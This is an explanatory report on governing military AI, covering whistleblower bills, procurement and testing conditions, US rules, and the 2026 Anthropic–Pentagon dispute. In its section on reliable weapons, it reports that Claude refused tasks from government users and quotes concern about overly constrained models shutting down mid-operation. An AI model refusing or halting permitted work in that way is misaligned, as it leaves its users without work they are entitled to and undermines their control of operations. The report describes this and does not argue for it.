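Under Grassley's bill, employees could report violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Anyone whose employer retaliated could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

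The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for reporting illegal exports, especially of advanced AI chips. The version that the Senate passed, US Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, has these main terms:

- An informant can receive between 10% and 30% of the fines that the government collects.
- Foreigners qualify unless they are on certain US sanctions or export blacklists.
- Informants can report anonymously, but the government may require their names before it pays them.
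- Anyone seeking an award must submit the information under penalty of perjury, and officials can bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.
- Employers may not retaliate, except against someone who knowingly makes a false report.

The bill generally rules out payment for information that someone obtained by committing a crime. It makes an exception if the informant reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm, though the exception oddly doesn't mention deaths.

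The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to an announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House version left committee in April and was still waiting for a vote in June. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes several chip measures in the defence bill's final text, published on 8 December, but mentions neither whistleblower proposal.

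| Law or bill | What people report | Protects jobs | Pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the US government | Yes | Usually 15–30% of the recovery | In force |
| SEC programme | Violations of securities law | Yes | 10–30% of penalties collected | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Dangers and violations involving AI | Yes | No | In committee in June 2026 |
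| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Illegal exports | Yes | 10–30% of fines collected | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 |

The chips bill could make military misuse harder by helping to keep advanced chips from a hostile army. This approach, called denial, would rely on fining smugglers, whom the United States can sometimes reach, rather than the army itself. Neither bill would pay an American for reporting that the US military was automating part of the nuclear launch process.

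### Reporting on one's own military

The contractor's engineer already has some protection. US law prohibits defence contractors from punishing employees who tell Congress or an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The engineer could also sue under the False Claims Act, because the contractor took the army's money after falsely certifying its software. If the army paid $150 million for software that turned out to be worthless, the contractor would owe three times that, or $450 million. Without insurance, it could pay only $300 million, but the engineer's share of that would still be between $45 million and $90 million.

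The case is much weaker if the army knew about the missing trials. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government pays in full despite knowing that a supplier broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence the requirement did not matter to it. An official in a hurry could therefore ruin the engineer's case by accepting the software anyway.

Secrecy can be an even greater obstacle. In 1996 an engineer called Nira Schwartz sued TRW, a missile-defence contractor, for allegedly exaggerating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. The Justice Department declined to join the suit, and a court dismissed it after the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

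A whistleblower who gives classified evidence to the press risks prison. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter secret documents about American drone strikes. The documents suggested that during one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets. In 2021 a court sentenced him to 45 months in prison. American courts have not let defendants in such cases argue that the disclosure served the public. A private fund that paid for classified documents would probably put its own staff at risk of prosecution too.

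Rewards could even reduce reporting in these conditions. Someone who would have reported a violation out of conscience may instead weigh the reward against the risk of years in prison, and few rewards are large enough to justify that risk.

A government could avoid some of these problems by letting cleared inspectors receive classified reports and pay for them from a fixed fund, so that rewards would not depend on a public trial or a fine. But the inspectors would still work for the government they were investigating. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's.

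The False Claims Act partly solves the problem of a government that won't act, because whistleblowers can continue their suits without the government. Suits continued this way produced 43% of the money from whistleblower suits in 2025, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*, although the disputed Johnson & Johnson verdict accounts for most of that. But the government can usually get a whistleblower's suit dismissed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023.

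If the state is the offender, a fine-insured bounty loses most of its deterrent effect. Lawmakers loyal to the government can set the fine at zero, and a fine on an army only moves public money from one account to another. Hanson's bounty hunters could in principle expose individual officers, but they would have to prove their case in the state's own courts. In the mid-sized state, an analyst who reported that the software marked every adult man as a combatant would be more likely to go to prison than to receive a bounty.

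### Rewards from another state

Another government could pay the analyst instead. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which began in 1984 to fight terrorism, has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. It also covers attacks by foreign governments, and in 2022 it offered up to $10 million for information about six Russian military intelligence officers whom the United States blamed for the NotPetya malware. A related programme pays up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of foreigners whom international courts have accused of war crimes. These programmes target officials, who can lose their freedom to travel even if their government protects them at home.

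An engineer at the mid-sized state's foreign supplier would be easier to recruit than the analyst. The engineer lives outside the state's control and knows that the company built a setting for selecting people by age and sex. The supplier's home government could pay for the report out of a fine on the supplier, much as the chips bill would pay for reports about smugglers. This would not punish the army, but it might lead the supplier to stop maintaining the software.

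People inside a closed state may never hear about a reward. During the Korean War, the United States offered $100,000 and asylum to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, flew one to South Korea in September 1953. He received the money but said he had not known about the offer.

Informants in such a state also need a way to leave the country, often with relatives. Ordinary asylum is uncertain, because their government can describe the case as a normal prosecution for revealing secrets. Since 1949, US law has let the CIA bring up to 100 people a year, including family members, into the country for national security reasons. That could protect a few senior informants, but not the staff of a large military programme.

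The CIA's role also shows why other states would treat these rewards as espionage. Intelligence services pay foreign officers for their countries' military secrets, and in 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. Evidence about nuclear launch software might also help an enemy plan a first strike, so even a government that was breaking no agreement would have a legitimate reason to stop informants. Governments can also offer rewards for exposing informants. Since 2017, Beijing has offered up to 500,000 yuan for tips about foreign spies.

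False reports are more dangerous between states than in a fraud case. An Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told intelligence officers that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used the story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and he later admitted lying. A government can withhold a cash reward until technical detection or a second witness confirms the report, but it often has to offer asylum before then.

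Governments might be less likely to suspect spying if an international body paid for the reports. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted disarmament treaties to give citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Under a similar agreement on military AI, the international body could pay for reports about any member and ask only whether a prohibited system existed, not how the rest of the command network worked. A government that planned to cheat would have little reason to join, but its refusal could make other states suspicious.

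## Conditions that governments set when they buy military AI

An army can refuse to pay until its own staff have watched the desert trials, so it doesn't have to wait for an informant to tell it that they never happened.

### How a buyer can reward safer design

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, explains that engineers choose the training data, the software's structure and the means of human oversight early on, and that changing them later is difficult and expensive. Allenhöfer would therefore put legal requirements into the competition for the contract. A product would be disqualified if it failed to comply with the laws of war, which would be broken down into criteria that somebody can check. Other qualities,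 such as explainability and robustness, would earn it points.

The effect of points depends on how many the army gives. Suppose two firms bid for the contract to find enemy vehicles in drone video. Firm A is cheaper, and firm B has invested more in safety. The scores are invented.

| | Price | Performance | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, safety worth 20 points | 50 | 27 | 6 | 83 |
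| Firm B, safety worth 20 points | 42 | 26 | 18 | 86 |
| Firm A, safety worth 10 points | 60 | 27 | 3 | 90 |
| Firm B, safety worth 10 points | 50.4 | 26 | 9 | 85.4 |

Firm B wins if safety is worth 20 points out of 100, but loses if the army moves ten of those points to price. Scoring also lets a firm make up for poor safety with a low bid, so anything the army can't do without should be mandatory.

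After the award, the army can pay in stages. Holding back slightly more than $200 million until it has the trial results would cancel the contractor's gain from skipping the trials, as the follow-on contract did in the earlier calculation. But buyers don't always use such payments well. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed Martin hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees for the F-35 fighter while deliveries fell further behind schedule.

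Updates need their own conditions, because a model that passed its tests may fail them after retraining. Allenhöfer proposes requiring the manufacturer to accept a new legal review whenever an update changes the system beyond a certain threshold, and to make any changes the review requires. If the supplier decides whether an update has crossed the threshold, the army may never hear about the retraining. It would be safer to test every update on the same set of desert videos, which the supplier has never seen and so can't train on.

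Finally, the army can suspend or end the contract, but this threat is credible only if the army can buy elsewhere. In 2003 the US Air Force took about $1 billion of rocket launches away from Boeing because the company had obtained confidential documents belonging to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force could do this because Lockheed Martin had a suitable rocket. Three years later the two companies merged their launch businesses, so the Air Force could no longer switch from one to the other.

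### The contractor's software in six phases

Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide a typical military purchase into six phases. For software the phases often overlap or repeat. The contractor's product might go through them like this:

1. **Assessing the need.** The army decides whether it needs AI for this job and where it expects to fight. Other officials can question its reasoning, but there is nothing to test yet. If the planners forget the desert, the later phases will probably leave it out too.
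2. **Specifying the requirements.** "Accurate vehicle detection" is only a promise. "At most one false alarm per hundred detections in each terrain" is something the army can measure.
3. **Inviting bids.** Suppliers describe their training data and past results. These are also promises, unless the army demands the underlying test records.
4. **Choosing a supplier.** The army can run the rival products on the same hidden videos. Britain's defence ministry began a pilot of this kind in November 2025, a shared platform for testing AI models against its own benchmarks. The army can also negotiate for access to logs and the right to test again.
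5. **Managing the contract and delivery.** This is when the managers skip the desert trials. If the contract asks for a certificate, the army receives a signed promise. If an army inspector has to attend the trials and take away the raw video, the managers will find it much harder to invent the results.
6. **Reviewing the purchase.** The army compares the system's mistakes in the field with the test results before it awards the follow-on contract. It can't do this if the software keeps no record of why it chose each target.

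Even honest trials can't practically show that a very rare failure is as rare as the supplier claims. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the army can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Three hundred flawless trials would therefore support a claim of fewer than one error in a hundred. The command software in the section on liability had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 flawless trials in realistic crises. For the rarest and worst failures, the army therefore has to rely on the supplier's word, however strict the contract is.

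Trials also have to resemble wartime conditions. Testers who fly over the same convoy three hundred times on one clear morning learn little about how the software performs at dusk, or against an enemy who covers vehicles with painted sheets. Goussac and Boulanin add that engineers often can't explain how a machine-learning system reached its output, which makes it hard to predict where else it will fail. Older hardware, such as a missile, generally gives the same result from the same inputs, so testers can be more confident.

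### Could buyers raise standards together?

A single army's conditions may change only the product it buys. Allenhöfer argues that if several major buyers adopted similar conditions, suppliers would have strong commercial reasons to meet them across their whole product range. The argument follows the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to follow European Union rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, switched iPhones worldwide to the USB-C charging port after the EU decided to require it.

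Software is easier to vary between customers than a charging port, so the contractor could sell Germany a version that refuses to select targets by age and sex, and sell the mid-sized state a version that allows it. Arms makers have long done something similar, as when the Soviet Union exported tanks with weaker armour than those it kept. One buyer's requirements should spread more to other buyers when they lead to improvements that cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. A supplier that has paid for thousands of hours of desert video to satisfy one army has little reason to leave the resulting improvement out of the software it sells to others. Shared criteria might therefore reduce accidents worldwide but do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

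Smaller buyers may be unable to test what they buy. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah for African governments to share the work of testing. It cites a count of drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and nineteen African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. The count came to 167 types or purchases, not all of which necessarily used AI. Existing controls on arms transfers don't require independent checks of autonomous features.

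Under the proposal, suppliers would have to declare a system's autonomous functions and the limits on its targeting, hand over test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Regional assessors would check the system on delivery and after updates, and a buyer could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. If an independent desert trial costs $5 million, ten armies that split the bill equally would pay $500,000 each. A supplier would also find it harder to ignore ten armies acting together, especially where few firms sell what they need.

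The Future Society offers the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for pooled checking. The precedent is imperfect because the commission oversees a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Africa but relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections. A software update can also change an AI system overnight, a problem that inspectors of nuclear material don't face. Pooled checking helps only governments that want to know whether their weapons work as advertised. A government that wanted a less restricted system could stay out and buy alone.

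### Speed, expertise and missing evidence

Armies are under pressure to drop conditions that slow down purchases. The F-35 went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011, according to Goussac and Boulanin, whereas the defence technology firms Palantir and Anduril told British MPs that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Ukraine has gone furthest in shortening the process. Its military units can buy any of more than 1,000 products directly through an online market. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public, and the government has said it doesn't intend to propose regulation of military AI. For a country fighting an invasion, a delay of several months can easily lead to more deaths than a poorly tested drone would.

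The United States has sought similar speed, although it has not been invaded. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, using a procedure that avoids most ordinary purchasing rules. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

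Good testing is also expensive and needs skilled staff, who are scarce and could earn more elsewhere. Goussac and Boulanin want every state to have its own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to outside experts it trusts. In the United States, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut funding for its independent operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

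Many governments have endorsed principles of responsible military AI, and nearly all of these principles call for reliability and traceability. Goussac and Boulanin studied purchasing reforms in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, interviewed officials, and found it difficult to establish how states apply their principles when they buy military AI. Armies may be applying them in secret contracts, or may not be applying them at all. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. Suppliers could then design for the requirements from the start, and outsiders could notice when an army lowered them.

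### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, a commander may study an area and send in a weapon that then chooses its own targets, without a person approving every shot. The directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests.

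Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. A system that attacks only targets chosen by a human operator generally doesn't need these approvals. The contractor's software in the first example may therefore avoid review if the drones only suggest vehicles to an analyst, who decides what to strike. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

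Congress has not written the directive into law, but it has passed laws that require the Pentagon to report on how it uses the directive. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that describes the weapon and gives the reasons for the waiver. The act also requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act sets no minimum performance and requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year. A nuclear command's early-warning software might have far fewer users and so be exempt.

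In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much stricter framework as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association lists its main requirements:

- Personnel must exercise appropriate human judgment and hold ultimate responsibility for the use of force.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
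- The independent testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could supply the settings log that a war crimes prosecutor needs, if the army doesn't destroy it. Weil's proposal for near-miss damages depends on knowing how often near misses occur. The repository would help to show this, but its value would depend on who could read it. The nuclear ban would presumably rule out the major power's automatic launch order in the third example, but it would still let software alert an officer to incoming missiles. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, which the committee's text did not do.

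None of this framework was law when negotiators published a compromise bill on 8 December. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing include a network of regional test centres, changes to an alternative testing route for some programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Neither title has a section headed human judgment, targeting records, incident reporting or nuclear launch. The framework may have survived elsewhere in the bill, since the previous year's act had its AI subtitle in a later title, on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

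| Measure | Main effect | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment, testing and senior approval | Pentagon policy, open to waiver |
| Defence act for 2024 | Congress hears of changes to the directive within 30 days | Law |
| Defence act for 2025 | Annual reports to Congress, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons | Law |
| Defence act for 2026 | Notice of waivers; assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Law |
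| Senate committee's framework | The six requirements above | Approved by the committee in June; not law |
| Compromise bill for 2027 | Regional test centres and changes to testing routes | Proposed; not law |

The act for 2025 also states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy is much weaker than the committee's ban.

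### Who can bind the buyer?

The army's conditions bind the contractor, but the army can usually waive them. Let w be the chance, in the contractor's estimate, that the army will drop the desert trials and pay anyway. Let R be the payment that depends on the trials and B the gain from skipping them. A contractor that runs the trials receives R. One that skips them gains B and still receives R with probability w. Running them therefore pays only if

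(1 − w) × R > B.

If B is $200 million, R has to exceed $400 million when the contractor thinks there is a 50% chance of a waiver. If the contractor thinks the chance is 90%, R has to exceed $2 billion, which is probably more than the software is worth.

An army has its own reasons to insist on some conditions. It wants software that finds tanks in the desert, and shooting at farm trucks wastes missiles. It has less reason to insist on a condition that mainly protects foreign civilians or prevents a very unlikely war. In the mid-sized state, the setting that marks every adult man as a combatant may even be one of the army's requirements. (A supplier can set conditions on the army instead, as Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.)

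Other institutions, including the legislature, can bind the buyer, but their rules can leave it considerable freedom. Congress created the operational testing office in 1983, and by law a major weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported on realistic tests. The report doesn't have to be favorable, and the Pentagon can buy many weapons before full production. It approved full production of the F-35 only in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft under what was officially low-rate production. A notice of a waiver is an even weaker check, since it can reach Congress a month after the decision, when the drones may already be in use.

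Legislators can also put pressure on individual officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's 2027 bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. This is a very small penalty, but it falls on people who can meet those objectives. For catastrophic misuse, Congress's most serious threat is to withhold money from the programme. To do that, Congress would have to know that the programme existed, and a majority would have to be willing to confront the president, perhaps during a war.

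Auditors can point out problems to legislators, but they can't stop a payment themselves. The GAO's criticism of the F-35 fees had some effect, since the compromise bill has a section on implementing the GAO's recommendations. This kind of pressure works slowly, so it suits a fighter that will be in production for decades better than software that changes every few months.

Allied buyers are promising because a contractor can still lose money if its own army waives a condition. Suppose that the army and two allies each hold back $110 million until they see the results of the same desert trials. If the army waives the condition and pays, the contractor still loses $220 million from the allies, more than it gained by skipping the trials. However, the allies would need to see the real results and buy enough to withhold that much. If the contractor makes nine-tenths of its sales to its own army,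 they probably can't.

The mid-sized state's government controls its parliament and auditors, so pressure would have to come from the other customers of its foreign contractor. Those customers could refuse to buy from a firm that sells a setting for marking every adult man as a combatant. But their own versions of the software wouldn't include the setting, so their tests would never find it.

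## Conditions that AI companies set on military customers

The foreign contractor's own engineers built the setting that marks every adult man as a combatant, so the contractor doesn't need a test to find it. The contractor could refuse to build such a setting, or it could sell the software with a usage restriction, which is a contract term that forbids the customer certain uses. The restriction could forbid the army to select targets by age and sex.

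### What gives a refusal force

A supplier has the most influence before the army signs a contract. Suppose the supplier forbids a use worth $500 million to the army, and its software is worth $300 million more to the army than the next best product, which allows that use. The army will then buy the rival product. If the supplier's software is worth $2 billion more, the army will probably accept the restriction.

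After the army signs, the restriction works like any other threat. Let L be what the army would lose if the supplier withdrew, B its gain from the forbidden use, and p the chance that a breach leads to withdrawal. The restriction deters if

p × L > B.

The army's loss from having to switch suppliers, L, grows over time as it trains staff on the software and builds other systems around it. If switching would cost $3 billion and the forbidden use is still worth $500 million, deterrence requires p, the probability that a breach leads to that loss, to exceed one in six. The supplier must therefore be able to detect the breach and act on it.

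Suppliers that run the service themselves can monitor how it is used and cut it off. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet to the waters near Crimea so that drone boats could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused, and the attack failed. A supplier whose software runs on the army's own secret network may be unable to monitor its use or switch it off. It could sue the government for breach of contract, but American courts usually award only money in such cases. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a form of denial, because it requires neither detection nor a lawsuit.

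### How the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the best-documented attempt to restrict a military customer. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the weapon. The Pentagon accepted these terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025.

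That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, and officials asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, six days earlier. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently this one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and its chief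 executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

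Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

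### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to deny or disrupt its use |
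| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion remains in force |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon's whole case was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

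In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. The majority wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it can cover a supplier with good intentions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252 but disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

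On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

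### Reliable weapons and elected control

The Pentagon's practical argument is that soldiers need software that follows their orders. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Claude had refused tasks from government users before. The example the government cited most, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arose because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael stated that in December Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two restrictions. If they meant that, the arrangement would be unworkable for a ship under missile attack.

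At first Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. The government then shifted its argument to future versions, which Anthropic trains and could make behave differently. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that many other suppliers could also hide a change in their software. The appeals judges gave more weight to the military's need to keep updating its AI systems, writing that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

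Its other argument is about democracy, since voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. If every supplier could write its own rules of war, commanders might have to follow a dozen companies' policies at once, and a company could block a lawful operation because it disliked the government. Even if Anthropic's two restrictions sound sensible, another supplier's might not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

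Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Anthropic argued that it knows where its own model fails, and that Claude is not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. Amodei also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company claimed the freedom most sellers have to refuse to provide a product for a purpose they consider dangerous. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

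The principle that elected officials should control the military is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject the restrictions and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to punish the company for proposing them. A supplier that offers to leave has not taken control of anything. The worry about reliability is more serious, but it applies to any model whose maker trains the next version, including the models that replaced Claude.

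The rulings also leave suppliers with a dilemma. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so p in the formula above was close to zero. A restriction that the supplier could enforce, by cutting off access or training the model to refuse, would be much more effective. But under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the power to deny the military the use of a product makes a supplier a risk.

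### What rival suppliers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. A few days earlier, Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order.

OpenAI published parts of that agreement. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software, and its security-cleared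 staff stay involved. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". The terms reportedly discourage mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give Google no right to veto lawful operations.

Most of this wording is public only in extracts or press reports, so the full contracts may be stricter or looser. OpenAI's term on weapons seems to add little, because it forbids what the Pentagon's policy already forbids, and the Pentagon writes that policy. OpenAI has argued that the contract holds the military to the rules as they stood at signing, but the published sentence doesn't clearly do so. The term on surveillance adds more, because it covers bought data, which the government can otherwise often use without a warrant.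 OpenAI also runs the models itself, so it may be better placed to notice a breach than Anthropic was.

### Why "lawful use" forbids little

One advantage of an "any lawful use" clause is that all suppliers work to the same standard, which elected legislators can tighten for everyone at once. But the clause permits any use that legislators have not outlawed.

No federal statute clearly forbids the government from using AI to combine purchased location records with other data and work out who attended a protest or visited a clinic. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected by apps, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it used them without warrants. An analyst could follow a few people with these records, while an AI system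 could analyze data on millions.

The law on weapons leaves similar gaps. No treaty bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon's directive allows them after a review. There is also no treaty that stops the major power in the third example from connecting its warning software to a nuclear launch order. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have no contractual grounds to object.

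The "any lawful use" clause forbids the mid-sized state to mark every adult man as a combatant, because the laws of war forbid it. But the state's own lawyers would decide whether the list was lawful, probably in secret. This also happens in democracies. For years the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and government lawyers and a secret court considered this legal. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, but only after Edward Snowden had leaked its existence. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a supplier that objected in 2010 would have breached its contract.

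A specific restriction can prevent some of these arguments. For example, a supplier with access to the logs could check whether software has selected targets by age without deciding what the laws of war require. "Mass surveillance" is almost as open to interpretation as "lawful", so a restriction on it needs more precise wording to work.

### Did the restrictions change what armies do?

Nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic's two restrictions ever prevented a military operation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose. If that is true, the restrictions had little to prevent. They may have discouraged officials from planning such uses, but there is no evidence of it.

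The dispute mainly changed the supplier, which has happened before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract expire in 2019, and other companies took over. That October the military used Maven in the helicopter attack in Syria that injured Barakat. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that by March 2026 Claude was part of a version of Maven made by the contractor Palantir.

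Even a supplier that can cut off access may achieve little. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere within days of the report. SpaceX's restriction on Starlink did more to change military conduct, because Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to and SpaceX only had to leave the coverage off. But the refusal protected a Russian fleet that was attacking Ukraine, which illustrates the Pentagon's worry about leaving such decisions to company owners.

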